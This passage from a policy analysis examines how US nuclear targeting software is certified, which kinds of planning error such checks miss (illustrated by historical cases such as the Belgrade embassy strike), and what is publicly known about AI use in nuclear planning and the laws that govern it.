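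The instruction's wording strongly implies that NSCCA checkers take the plan as given, although it never states that the choice of target is outside the analysis. The checkers examine a program against its safety requirements. To judge whether a target was well chosen, they would need the intelligence and national guidance behind the choice, and the instruction does not mention giving them either.

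The Department of the Air Force's *DAFPD91-1* (2026), a policy directive from January, extends surety further than the four Department of Defense standards do, but it does not appear to cover target selection or war planning. It commits the service to maintaining the surety of each of its nuclear weapons from storage through to "delivering it on the target". This includes delivery, but on a target that someone has already selected. The directive also applies to weapons in Air Force custody, whereas STRATCOM writes the plan.

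### The rewrite of manual 91-119

The Air Force began rewriting the software manual in 2025. More than 80 weapons safety experts from the Air Force, industry and other parts of government met for three days to work on it (Segura, *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria*). The work took place at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico in early June, and publication was expected later in 2025, according to a photograph caption (Catanach, 2025, *DAFMAN 91-119 re-write*).

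The new version does not appear to have come out on schedule. In July 2026 the Air Force's publications site still listed the 2020 manual with its 2022 changes, and there is no sign of an announcement since. The aircraft planning exemption and the rules on targeting data therefore seem to still apply.

Little is public about what will change. Segura reports that the Safety Center wants to give development programs more flexibility and keep up with new technology and cybersecurity requirements, while still meeting the Department of Defense's standards. Colonel Andrew Lazar, who heads the weapons safety division, told participants that his team would help them comply "without slowing you down". The article does not mention targeting or mission planning. In another caption, Catanach records a discussion of proposed changes to "Section 4.3.1.2". The current manual has no paragraph with that number,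 so the draft may have reorganised the chapter on verification, which contains the rules for NSCCA and NSATE. That would be a significant part of the manual to revise, but the number doesn't show whether the rules would become stricter or looser.

### The Navy and STRATCOM

Neither Air Force document applies to the Navy, whose own department certifies its weapon systems. The Air Force's distinction between programs that produce data and programs that check it therefore does not show how the Navy treats the mission planning and fire control software from Dahlgren.

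As far as is known, the same laboratory at Dahlgren develops the software and checks its quality. The Air Force's rules would not count these checkers as independent, because they work in the same laboratory as the developers. The Navy may well require an additional outside check, so this difference is not evidence that its software receives less scrutiny.

A STRATCOM branch produces certified copies of the master software discs when Air Force Global Strike Command asks for them. If the missile instruction conflicts with STRATCOM's emergency procedures, those procedures take precedence until the conflict is resolved. STRATCOM's role in NSCCA has shrunk. Under Global Strike Command's 2019 instruction, STRATCOM staff served as the two-person team during the analysis. Since April 2026, Global Strike Command has had to provide a qualified team itself. It may ask STRATCOM for help, but it must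 do so at least three weeks ahead and supply the funds.

This work concerns missile software and does not show what standard STRATCOM applies to ISPAN. Manual 91-119 covers organisations that develop, operate or buy Air Force nuclear weapon systems. ISPAN plans for submarines as well as missiles and bombers, and is not part of any one weapon system. One provision extends the manual to "nuclear weapon system software" that only interfaces with covered software. Someone could argue that this includes ISPAN, because STRATCOM's targeting messages can feed directly into a launch centre's computer, but ISPAN would still have to count as nuclear weapon system software. The provision also points to regression testing, which would examine the connection after a change, not how ISPAN selects targets.

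STRATCOM may have unpublished internal rules for certifying its planning software. Some of its instructions become public through freedom of information requests. The Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, used one to obtain a June 2020 instruction on missile warning and the detection of nuclear explosions, which Hayes (2026) examines in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*. A similar request could reveal whether anyone independent of ISPAN's developers examines the programs that choose aimpoints and assign weapons, which the public Air Force rules do not require.

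## Which planning errors would certified software not catch?

Targeting can go wrong in three ways. A fault or an intruder may change the data between the planner and the weapon. The data may arrive unchanged but give the wrong location. Or the location and arithmetic may be correct, but the plan may depend on a false assumption about the target, the weapon or the enemy. Certification protects best against the first kind of error, but the best-documented planning errors are of the other two kinds.

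### What each check can detect

If a computer stores longitude in units of one hundred-thousandth of a degree, a fault that flips the binary digit worth 16,384 units changes the longitude by 0.16 degrees, or nearly 12 kilometres at 50 degrees north. The analyst in the earlier example moved an aimpoint about as far by swapping two digits. Comparing the copy with the original will reveal the flipped digit but not the analyst's mistake, because that mistake is in both.

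Encryption hides data from outsiders, and an authentication code, a value calculated from the message and a secret key, lets the receiver detect changes made on the way. Bit-for-bit comparison finds any difference between two copies. None of these methods would catch the analyst's wrong coordinate, because it was wrong before the data was sent or copied.

Range checks reject values outside set limits, such as a latitude above 90 degrees or a target beyond the missile's reach. They can catch a large mistake, such as when someone enters the longitude as the latitude and the aimpoint lands in another hemisphere, but they would usually miss an error of 13 kilometres.

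Independent recalculation can catch more errors, depending on where the second calculation starts. A second program that uses the same coordinate will reveal a programming fault in the first, but if that coordinate wrongly places a bunker in a town, the warhead will still be aimed at the town. A second analyst who locates the bunker again from new imagery has a good chance of noticing the error.

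| Check | Data changed on the way | Wrong place, correctly recorded | Sound calculation, bad assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption with authentication | Detects it | No | No |
| Bit-for-bit comparison with the original | Detects it | No | No |
| Range checks | Only if the value leaves the limits | Only large errors | Rarely |
| Recalculation from the same inputs | If it uses an intact copy | No | No |
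| Recalculation from fresh evidence | Usually | Often | Only if the second team questions the assumption |

NSCCA, the Air Force's strictest software examination, would not fill the gaps in the last two columns because it appears to take the planned target as given.

### Decades of damage estimates without fire

For decades, US planners counted the blast damage from a nuclear explosion but not the damage from the fires it would start. Eden's *Whole World on Fire* traces the omission to the Air Force's doctrine of precision bombing. The doctrine led to very good predictions of blast but did little to advance the Air Force's knowledge of fire. Experts outside the military reinforced the imbalance.

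Planners had been warned about fire. In 1952 three analysts at RAND, the Air Force's research organisation, wrote that a five-megaton bomb on a city would cause a firestorm as far as four miles from the explosion, according to Burr (2020) in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*. The slide rule that Kephart presented 25 years later still had damage curves only for blast.

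Eden's best-known illustration is a single nuclear weapon exploding at the Pentagon. The blast crushes the building and knocks down those nearby, and within tens of minutes a mass fire covers 40 to 65 square miles. A summary by the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records, gives the fire's outer radius as 6.4 miles. A circle with that radius would cover 129 square miles, while an area of 65 square miles has a radius of about 4.6 miles, so someone probably swapped two digits. A reader can find this error because the summary also gives the area, but a lone coordinate in a target file has no second figure to check it against.

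Leaving out fire raised the number of weapons that planners thought they needed. Bakich, in a review of the book, argues that the United States bought far more nuclear weapons than it otherwise "needed" because it considered only blast. In a hypothetical case where blast from one warhead destroys everything within 3 kilometres and fire destroys everything within 5, counting fire makes the destroyed area about 2.8 times as large. Planners could then cover a large city with just over a third as many warheads. Counting fire would not reduce the number needed for missile silos or deep bunkers, which a surface fire might leave intact, so the total excess depends on how many weapons the plan assigned to softer targets.

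Leaving out fire seemed cautious when planners estimated whether a target would be destroyed, but it also made the harm to civilians look smaller. Planners had to limit damage around a target, and some attacks that met the limit when fire was ignored would have exceeded it once fire was counted.

Planners had reasons for leaving out fire damage, which is harder to predict than blast damage because it depends on the weather and on what there is to burn. Another review, Atomic Archive's *Whole World on Fire*, names this uncertainty and organisational resistance as the two obstacles that slowed work on fire models. A planner who must be confident of a certain level of damage also has reason to count only the reliable effects. In a reply to a critic, Eden rejected both conspiracy and organisational interests as explanations. She argued that people had learned to see the problem as one of blast,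 so they kept getting better at solving that problem.

Zimmerman also raised a technical objection in his *Physics Today* review of Eden's *Whole World on Fire*. Eden's opening comparison used explosions at ground level, but the radius of blast damage depends strongly on the height of the explosion. A higher burst would extend the blast damage and narrow the gap between blast and fire. That affects how much planners underestimated the damage, but it does not justify counting fire damage as zero.

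Planners nearly added fire damage to their calculations in the early 1990s, but did not. Certified software would have made no difference during the decades when they left fire out. If the requirement is to calculate blast damage, a program that does so correctly passes certification, and a second program written to the same requirement gives the same results.

### The 95 per cent rule in 1964

A damage requirement can also increase the number of weapons even when the model has no errors. In June 1964 General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, circulated *Review of the SIOP Guidance* (Taylor, 1964), a Joint Staff review of the guidance for SIOP-64. It records a goal of 90 per cent damage expectancy for all targets except hardened enemy nuclear forces. The guidance called this level "highly desirable and probably attainable".

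The 95 per cent figure was partly a ceiling, because damage expectancy at any one aimpoint was not to exceed it "except for those targets of highest priority". The National Security Archive (2018), which obtained the review, describes 95 per cent as the level the guidance set for those targets. The review gives some support for this reading, because it questions whether reaching 95 per cent against them was an efficient use of weapons.

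Because weapons come in whole numbers, a small increase in the required damage expectancy can add a whole weapon. In the earlier bunker example, two weapons gave a damage expectancy of 0.92 and three gave 0.98, so raising the requirement from 90 to 95 per cent means using three weapons instead of two. A program that adds weapons until the damage expectancy passes the threshold will always assign the third one. The people who set the threshold have to judge whether the last few percentage points justify another nuclear explosion.

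The Joint Staff recognised the problem and suggested more specific instructions. The existing guidance already let planners accept lower damage if the forces could not reach the goal. But the review also found that the guidance had assumed more reliable missiles than the planners eventually used in their calculations. If the three arrival factors in the bunker example multiply to 0.7 instead of 0.9, two weapons give only 0.80, and even the 90 per cent goal takes three.

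Thresholds mattered just as much for cities. Applying the Soviet standard of damage to 70 per cent of industrial floor space to China would have required attacks on 50 Chinese cities, while a 50 per cent standard would have required only 30. Another question listed for the review was whether casualties might put a factory out of action without severe damage to the building. If so, planners who measured only physical damage could assign more weapons to a factory that casualties would already have shut down.

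### Franklin Miller's review, 1989–1991

Civilians did not thoroughly review the SIOP until the Cold War had ended, according to Burr. Franklin Miller, a civilian official at the Pentagon, led the review. Kaplan, in *The Illogic of Nuclear Escalation*, traces it to a 1989 briefing where Miller and Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney learned that the plan aimed 725 nuclear weapons at the Soviet transport network. When Cheney asked why, the general giving the briefing did not know and never came back with an answer.

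Miller's team found a similar excess at an old missile-defence site outside Moscow with 68 interceptors. The plan required near-certain destruction of the site, and intelligence officers at SAC believed each interceptor had a high chance of shooting down a warhead. The JSTPS therefore assigned 69 warheads so that at least one would get through. After the Cold War, US inspectors found the system was useless. Without working interceptors, three warheads would have given a damage expectancy of 0.98, using the probabilities in the bunker example. The arithmetic was correct, and any program that used SAC's estimate would have given the same result.

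Other excesses came from treating each target separately. To destroy the Soviet tank army, the plan attacked the tanks, the factory that made them, the steel mill that supplied the factory, the plant that processed ore for the mill, and the mine. Some of SAC's analysts had already pointed out that destroying a few central links would cripple such a chain. In Moscow, one weapon could have hit a factory, the defence ministry and a railway yard, but the plan attacked each separately, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Bomb*. Miller's colleague Gil Klinger counted 689 weapons aimed within fifty miles of the city, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2020).

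One of Miller's assistants asked a JSTPS officer whether the United States could still achieve its aims with fewer weapons. The officer replied that the staff did not do that kind of analysis and was not allowed to set requirements; it aimed the weapons it had at the targets on the list. By contrast, according to the Arms Control Association, SAC's commander, General Jack Chain, told Congress in 1990 that he needed 10,000 weapons because SAC had identified 10,000 targets. As a result, nobody was responsible for asking how many weapons were enough.

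Kaplan reports that the review found the arsenal could shrink from roughly 12,000 weapons to 5,888 without changing the plan's broad aims. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Scratches Nuclear Targets in Soviet Bloc*, a 1991 report based on officials' accounts, also gives about 12,000 weapons, for about 8,500 targets. According to the report, the review removed from 1,000 to more than 2,000 of these targets, including unmanned command posts and reserve airstrips, and changed "overkill" rules that put four or more weapons on one target. But about 1,000 of the deleted targets were in Eastern Europe, where the Warsaw Pact was collapsing, so some of the reduction reflected political change rather than the correction of earlier mistakes.

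The accounts also differ on who wanted the review. Kaplan credits Cheney, while the newspaper's sources said military leaders had asked for it. According to GAO, the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs began it together in November 1989, and it ended in May 1991. The official records remain classified, so the exact weapon counts depend largely on Kaplan's research. The general finding is better supported because the newspaper reported it independently at the time.

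Much still depended on the threshold during a later review for President Obama. STRATCOM's commander, General Robert Kehler, told officials that a target might need two warheads for 90 per cent certainty but only one for 75 per cent, and he left the choice to them. Independent software could have confirmed both warhead counts, but it would not have helped the officials choose a threshold.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

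On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring 20 embassy staff. The strike was conventional, but it is a well-documented case of accurate weapons hitting the wrong building because planners had mislocated their target.

The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency, about 300 metres from the Chinese embassy. *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (Pickering, 1999), the official US explanation to the Chinese government, describes how the error arose. CIA officers had a street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but the bombs needed coordinates. None of the three maps they consulted showed the agency's building or the embassy's current site. An intelligence officer therefore took buildings with known addresses about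 a mile away, drew parallel lines from them to Bulevar Umetnosti, and wrongly assumed that house numbers ran the same way on both streets. The method came from military land navigation and gives only an approximate position.

Several databases could have exposed the mistake, but all of those that included the Chinese embassy listed it at the address it had left in 1996, about four miles away. The "no-hit" list of protected buildings was also wrong because its compilers had not built it independently of the target database, so reviewers who checked one against the other found no discrepancy. European Command's review only compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those that mapping analysts had entered in the database. CIA director George Tenet called this process "circular" in his testimony to Congress, *CIA Director Tenet on Accidental Bombing of China Embassy* (Tenet, 1999).

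Officials reviewed the nomination at three CIA meetings without discussing how the officer had found the building. Military staffs in Europe and at the Pentagon then considered the target's value, the best way to attack it and the danger to its surroundings. By mistake, nobody outside the Defense Department gave the package the further review it should have had. Deputy Secretary of Defense John Hamre explained in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* (1999) that senior officers did not normally question a target's coordinates when they approved it, and assumed that someone had already located it properly. Neither Hamre nor Tenet told Congress who gave the final approval.

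One intelligence officer did suspect an error. He had come across the nomination by chance and remembered having seen, years earlier, that the agency's headquarters was a block away. His memory was the only source in the process that did not depend on the faulty location. On 4 May he telephoned an officer at the task force in Naples. He found support for his suspicion that evening but could not pass it on before leaving for a training course. When he called again on 7 May, the bomber was already on its way. The Independent reported that the CIA later commended him for his efforts.

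These accounts come from the government that dropped the bombs, and that government wanted to show the bombing was an accident. But they are unusually critical of its own procedures, and they agree on how the checks failed.

### How far Belgrade applies to nuclear planning

The nuclear planning chain has the same weak point, since its later steps mainly check that the data have not changed. The B-2 crew, which carried out its orders correctly, could not have recognised the embassy at night from high altitude, and a missile has no crew to notice a wrong target.

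The Belgrade case was also unusual because the CIA assembled the complete target package by itself, which it did not normally do. The package went from first consideration to attack in about two months, while planners working on a deliberate nuclear plan have far longer. Hamre said that an office building in a city is much harder to identify than an oil refinery or a railway yard. Missile silos and air bases, which analysts can watch for years, should also be easier to identify. Command posts in cities and targets that planners add during a crisis are closer to the Belgrade case.

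Hamre said that this was the only such misidentification among the 900 targets that US forces struck. At that rate, a nuclear plan with 2,000 targets would contain about two such errors. This estimate is rough because the two kinds of target differ and investigators had not yet explained 14 other cases of unintended damage in the campaign. A nuclear plan can also remain unused for decades, with no bombing to expose wrong locations.

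A large nuclear warhead aimed at the correct building would also have destroyed the embassy, so an error of 300 metres would hardly matter there, but it could matter a great deal against a hardened target. If the database placed the bunker from the earlier example 300 metres from its true position, one arriving weapon's chance of damaging it would fall from 0.79 to about 0.38, while the planning software would still show 0.79.

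Some of the remedies would suit either kind of planning. Hamre proposed that each target folder describe how analysts had found the location, with stricter standards for office buildings in cities. He thought senior officers would have questioned the Belgrade target if they had known how it was located. With that description, a reviewer could judge the evidence for a coordinate as well as the coordinate itself.

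### A reported case from 2026

Bloomberg and CNN have reported a similar failure in the war against Iran. On 28 February 2026, the opening day of the American and Israeli campaign, missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter's account of Bloomberg's investigation.

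People familiar with the military inquiry told Bloomberg that a US intelligence analyst discovered in 2019 that the site, which the Pentagon listed as an Iranian naval facility, was a school. The analyst recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database, and the correction never reached commanders. This account comes from the Russian broadcaster RT's summary of the Bloomberg story, *Probe Reveals Reason for US Bombing of Iranian Girls School* (2026). If it is right, the government again had the correct information, but not in the database that planners used.

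The evidence on the Iran school strike is weaker than for Belgrade. The Pentagon had not released its findings when The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed CNN's reporting, and President Trump said he had seen nothing to convince him that the missile was American. The newsletter's headline attributes the strike to AI, but its text lists "overreliance" on AI as one of four contributing causes, alongside flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts.

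## Where is AI being used in nuclear planning?

As of late 2026, the only uses of AI in planning that STRATCOM's commander has publicly confirmed are routing and asset management, which concern the movement and use of aircraft, ships and supplies. No known public document shows AI choosing nuclear targets or assigning weapons to them. This may be due to secrecy as well as restraint, since ISPAN's methods are not public.

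Officials rarely define AI. For decades, STRATCOM's computers have searched for good aimpoints and weapon assignments by following rules that people wrote, and some engineers would call that AI. In recent statements the term seems to mean machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data and uses them to handle new cases. Large language models, which power chatbots, are one kind of machine learning.

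### What commanders have told the public

General Anthony Cotton, then STRATCOM's commander, presented AI in 2024 mainly as a way to handle data. In August he told reporters it could help people analyse large amounts of intelligence and surveillance data (The Washington Times, 2024). He added that STRATCOM had no plans for anything like the automated launch computer in the 1983 film *WarGames*. In October he announced that the command was developing "human-led decision support tools" for leaders in complex, time-sensitive situations.

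Cotton came closest to describing nuclear planning that November, in remarks quoted in *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (Trevithick, 2025). He wanted to be able to promise options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours if the President asked for something new. Building an option on request is adaptive planning, which involves choosing aimpoints, weapons and timing. But the examples he then gave were narrower. They were processing intelligence more efficiently and knowing the status of US forces, and AI could speed up both without any change to the targeting programs.

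Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the missile and bomber forces, discussed AI at a symposium in March 2025. Major General Ty Neuman, its director of plans, warned that the United States would lose if it ignored AI. He wanted AI to find the fastest and most secure path for a message from the national leadership to the forces. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using AI to predict maintenance needs and spot trends in cybersecurity. In Trevithick's account, neither officer mentioned using AI to choose targets.

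Neuman also insisted on keeping a human in the loop, which usually means that a system cannot complete a step until a person acts or approves. He argued that AI is only as good as its data, and that nobody can trust its output if the data are corrupt. The person would make sure that the transmitted data are "exactly right". This check would help against an altered message, but not against an error like the one in Belgrade, which was already in the database.

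Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, the Air Force's deputy chief of staff for nuclear matters, told the same audience that a human, the President, would always decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. That assurance does not limit how much of the work on the President's options a machine might do.

Admiral Richard Correll, Cotton's successor, has continued the push for new technology, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in 'Tech-Saturated' World*. At an intelligence conference in Tampa, he predicted that the first country to use AI fully and responsibly for tasks such as analysis, planning and logistics would gain "a profound, possibly existential advantage". He also described decision-support and wargaming tools that could model missions quickly. These remarks were mostly about what AI could do. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that he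 admitted the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in putting new technology into service.

In June 2026, Correll gave a joint interview with General Randall Reed, head of US Transportation Command, which moves American troops and equipment around the world. Both commanders said their teams were increasingly using AI and machine learning to speed up planning for routing and asset management, according to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI*.

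Reed gave the most detailed examples. His command uses AI to predict how weather and sea states will speed up or slow down a movement, and to generate transport options that Correll can consider in his own planning. The interview therefore does not fully support the headline's phrase "war plans". "Routing" most likely means the movement of transport aircraft, ships and cargo, since neither commander mentioned the route of a bomber or cruise missile to its target.

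On nuclear forces, Correll promised to be "very deliberate" about technology and to keep a human in the loop "for decision-making". He did not specify whether this meant only the President's decision or also the many smaller decisions that planners make about aimpoints and weapons.

### Contracts, budgets and job advertisements

AI does not appear in spending records for nuclear planning software. ISPAN's Mission Planning and Analysis System is now part of an Air Force budget line that combines six formerly separate programs. The others include tools for joint planning, for showing national leaders their response options, and for tracking whether US missiles, aircraft and submarines are ready and likely to survive. HigherGov's *Strategic Mission Planning & Execution System (SMPES)* gives the line's development budget as $62.8 million in fiscal year 2024 and the request for 2026 as $75.2 million.

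The planned work includes adding weapon types, tightening cybersecurity and automating the delivery of new software. Part of the money supports planning for weapons in special access programs, which have stricter secrecy rules than ordinary classified work. HigherGov, a commercial site that tracks government spending, offers only a summary, so AI could appear in the full budget documents or in classified ones.

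In January 2026 Northrop Grumman won a $50 million order to maintain and modernise the planning software suite, with work at Offutt Air Force Base and in neighbouring Bellevue until October 2031. EnvZone's *Northrop Grumman Wins $50M Air Force Contract for Agile Software Development* (2026) reproduces the award notice, which describes ordinary software development and records that only one company made an offer. Northrop Grumman could add AI under the order over the next five years, but the description does not call for it.

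A much larger contract, for STRATCOM's general computer network, does mention AI. GDIT (2025), General Dynamics' information technology business, announced that it would integrate AI and machine learning into the command's "enterprise data" under the $1.5 billion contract, which it had won that May. Enterprise data could mean almost anything the headquarters stores, from personnel files to force status. If planners draw on the same data, AI could affect a nuclear plan without anyone changing the planning software.

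Job advertisements suggest where contractors expect work. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, from June 2026, describes a General Dynamics listing for an engineer to use AI to simplify command and control at STRATCOM. Lockheed Martin wanted an AI researcher to work on the nuclear deterrence mission at STRATCOM's headquarters. DEFCON AI was looking for an expert on STRATCOM to help model "planning constructs" and decisions across that mission.

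The New Republic concludes from these job listings that the military is increasingly building AI into nuclear command and control. The listings are reasonable evidence of intention, especially the DEFCON AI listing, which directly concerns planning. But a company may advertise a job to prepare a bid, build a prototype or study a problem, and none of the listings describes a working system that helped produce the current war plan.

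### The evidence for each planning task

The public evidence is uneven across the steps from intelligence to a finished option.

| Planning task | Public evidence of AI in US nuclear planning |
|---|---|
| Sorting intelligence | Commanders have named it as a goal |
| Nominating targets | None known |
| Assigning weapons | None known |
| Routes and timing | Confirmed use for routing, apparently of transport; none known for strikes |
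| Logistics | Confirmed use |
| Comparing options | Commanders have described tools they want; a contractor has advertised related work |

Sorting intelligence is probably the easiest place for AI to enter the chain, because that work can happen outside STRATCOM. An analyst elsewhere might use a language model to summarise reports about a suspected command bunker, and a mistaken summary could become an entry in the target database. When STRATCOM's planners later selected that entry, it might not show that a language model had helped write it.

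Something close to this happened in the spring of 2026, though not in nuclear planning. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. The military began planning a response before discovering that the report was false, according to Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, recounts that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a large language model to produce the report, and that the military had quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force.

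Biddle treats the incident as one that could have led to human extinction, but that would have required several further steps that did not happen. The account also relies on CNN's unnamed sources. The incident is relevant to nuclear planning in a more limited way, because a false report moved quickly from one analyst to operational planners, and the people planning the interception had no independent knowledge of the ship's cargo.

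Target nomination means proposing an installation for the target list. An article in The New Republic predicts that AI will matter most in finding missiles and launchers that the United States might attack before they fire. The military calls such attacks "left of launch" operations. AI would be well suited to finding mobile launchers, since a program can search far more satellite images than a team of analysts can. The article does not establish that STRATCOM uses AI to nominate mobile launchers for nuclear attack.

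Machine learning may help less with weapon assignment, because a conventional optimization program can already confirm that each assignment respects the limits planners have set. A learned model might suggest a good starting assignment faster, which would help when planners have minutes instead of months. The conventional program could then check and improve it.

AI could also affect strike routes and timing. A tool that predicts weather delays could help schedule a bomber's tanker aircraft, and using it to schedule the bomber itself would be a small extension. Such a tool can affect nuclear options through logistics even if AI is never used for targeting. If it wrongly predicts that tankers cannot reach a refuelling point in time, planners may drop an option that was available.

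Of the planning tasks, comparing options is the closest to the President's decision. To provide options within minutes, as Cotton promised, staff would have to build them quickly and decide which ones to present. A program that ranks ten options and puts three on the first screen has influenced the choice, even if the President can ask for the other seven. How much this matters depends on whether someone has time to look at the full list, and Cotton hoped to shorten the process.

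### AI-assisted targeting in conventional war

The US military is much more open about AI in conventional targeting than in nuclear planning. Its main conventional tool is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. Maven generates targets, matches munitions to them and assesses the damage after a strike, according to Defense One (2026). These tasks correspond to target nomination, weapon assignment and damage analysis in nuclear planning. The contract to expand Maven has a ceiling of nearly $100 million over five years.

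Maven proposes targets by comparing open sources with secret ones, such as the Defense Intelligence Agency's military databases. STRATCOM's planners also start from that agency's data, so a wrong record could affect both Maven's proposals and STRATCOM's nuclear plans. Maven could also expose the error if it detected that newer images or public maps contradicted the record. This is more likely if its designers treat the official database as one source among several than if they assume it is correct.

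US forces have used AI tools in several campaigns. A US Central Command official told Bloomberg that machine learning had helped find targets for the American strikes of 2 February 2024, which hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. The Pentagon used AI to support planning and intelligence analysis in the 2026 war with Iran, according to *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026). That campaign included the strike on the school in Minab.

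The largest published numbers on AI targeting come from Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. The Israeli military disputed the account and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

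If the officer's account is accurate, a human was in the loop every time. But a promise to keep a human in the loop doesn't specify how long that person must spend on each target or what evidence they must see. At the pace the officer described, one person could approve a nuclear plan with 2,000 targets in about 11 hours. Nobody has suggested that STRATCOM works like this, and a deliberate nuclear plan leaves months for review.

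In conventional campaigns, analysts can also compare a strike's predicted damage with the actual damage and learn that a model's choice was poor, although they may learn this late, as happened in Minab. Nuclear planning lacks this check, so STRATCOM would have to judge an AI tool from exercises, simulations and comparison with human planners.

Scharre and Depp describe nuclear AI as "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to AI for conventional planning, intelligence, operations and office work, though they mention some progress in cybersecurity for nuclear communications. Their assessment fits the budget records and Correll's interview. The situation could change quickly if tools that officers already use in conventional planning spread to nuclear planning, since the Mission Planning and Analysis System serves both.

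### Whether law and policy reach planning

The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which became law in December 2024, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. The policy covers the functioning of weapon systems, the validation of communications from command authorities, and the principle that humans must take positive action to execute a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

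None of the three areas Congress named clearly covers planning. If an AI tool had caused the earlier error that moved an aimpoint from a bunker to a town, the weapon would still have functioned, the order would have been genuine, and people would have carried it out. A lawyer might argue that "safeguards" includes the checks on a target list, but the three areas all concern weapons, orders and execution. The provision also contains no test for planning software.

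The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review goes further, promising that a person will take part in every step critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Preparing an option informs such a decision because the President chooses among the options that planners provide. Choosing the aimpoints in that option would then also be critical, since they determine what the order destroys.

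The sentence can also be read more narrowly. According to ChinaTalk's interview *Nukes and AI*, it appears in a paragraph about the danger of unintended escalation. A participant in the interview explains that the drafters wanted some language on AI in nuclear policy. They may have been thinking more of false warnings and accidental launches than of target lists. Even the wider reading would let an AI tool propose every aimpoint as long as a person approved the result. The review is also executive policy, which a later administration can replace without Congress.

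The New Republic describes a bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin that would ban AI from launching a nuclear first strike, and one from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand that would require a human in the loop for AI targeting and control systems. Neither had passed when the article appeared in June 2026. Gillibrand's bill is more relevant to planning because it mentions targeting. The article argues that this requirement already exists and would add little more than "a new button pusher".

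### What other nuclear states have promised

International commitments also focus on the use of nuclear weapons. In 2022 Britain and France joined the United States in promising human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, but it is again unclear whether this covers planning. In November 2024 President Biden and China's President Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan describes that agreement as covering the authorization and execution of launches, so it does not appear to restrict AI in target selection. Russia did not join either statement.

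There is even less evidence about actual use abroad. Recorded Future (2025), an American threat intelligence company, judged that China's military was likely using language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for intelligence work. It based this on a Chinese defence contractor's claim to have supplied such a model. This is some evidence about how China sorts intelligence, but not direct evidence about how it plans nuclear strikes.

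### The arguments for and against

Supporters of using AI point first to the amount of data. Cotton warned in 2024 that without AI, terabytes of information would "hit the floor" because nobody could process them. A planner who sees more of the available evidence should make fewer mistakes, and AI might be especially useful for finding errors that people have missed. A program that compared every target record with recent images could have flagged the embassy in Belgrade or the school in Minab if it had the images, but someone would still have had to act on the warning.

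Speed is a second benefit, though its value depends on how people use the time saved. If STRATCOM can build an option in ten minutes instead of two hours, reviewers could spend the remaining time checking the aimpoints, or STRATCOM could send the option to the President at once, as in Cotton's example.

In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Peters (2026) proposes that the Pentagon use AI and large language models to understand how a conflict might escalate, while people stay in charge of launch decisions. He argues that reducing human involvement in those decisions would probably bring more risk than benefit. This division is clear in principle, but a forecast that an enemy will back down after a limited strike could strongly influence a president who is deciding whether to order one. The forecast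 would also be hard to test, because nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war with each other, so a model has no examples to learn from.

Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, worries that AI used long before the launch decision could give leaders false confidence in what they know. Keeping a human in the loop is a poor safeguard against this, because that person would be the one who is overconfident.

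Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, points out that some of the risks come from machine learning itself. He accepts that AI can make operational planning more efficient, but wants governments to keep meaningful human control over nuclear decisions and judge each use of AI against the country's whole nuclear posture. A slightly unreliable planning tool might be tolerable in a force that can wait before responding, but reviewers would have little chance to catch its mistakes in a force that expects to launch within minutes of a warning.

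The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that large models are so opaque that an attacker's manipulation could spread through them unnoticed. It proposes that STRATCOM and other agencies write a common method for assessing risk, with stricter oversight wherever a failure could directly affect escalation or the credibility of deterrence. The stricter oversight would seem to apply to a tool that chose aimpoints, but usually not to one that scheduled spare parts.

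Outside debate has paid more attention to warning of an attack than to planning one. For example, Agahi (2026) considers in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* how AI could help process and verify information from early-warning systems, which already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches. Planners would also depend on this information in a crisis, because staff who rebuild a strike option during an attack need to know which enemy launchers have already fired. A false track could therefore lead them to select the wrong target.

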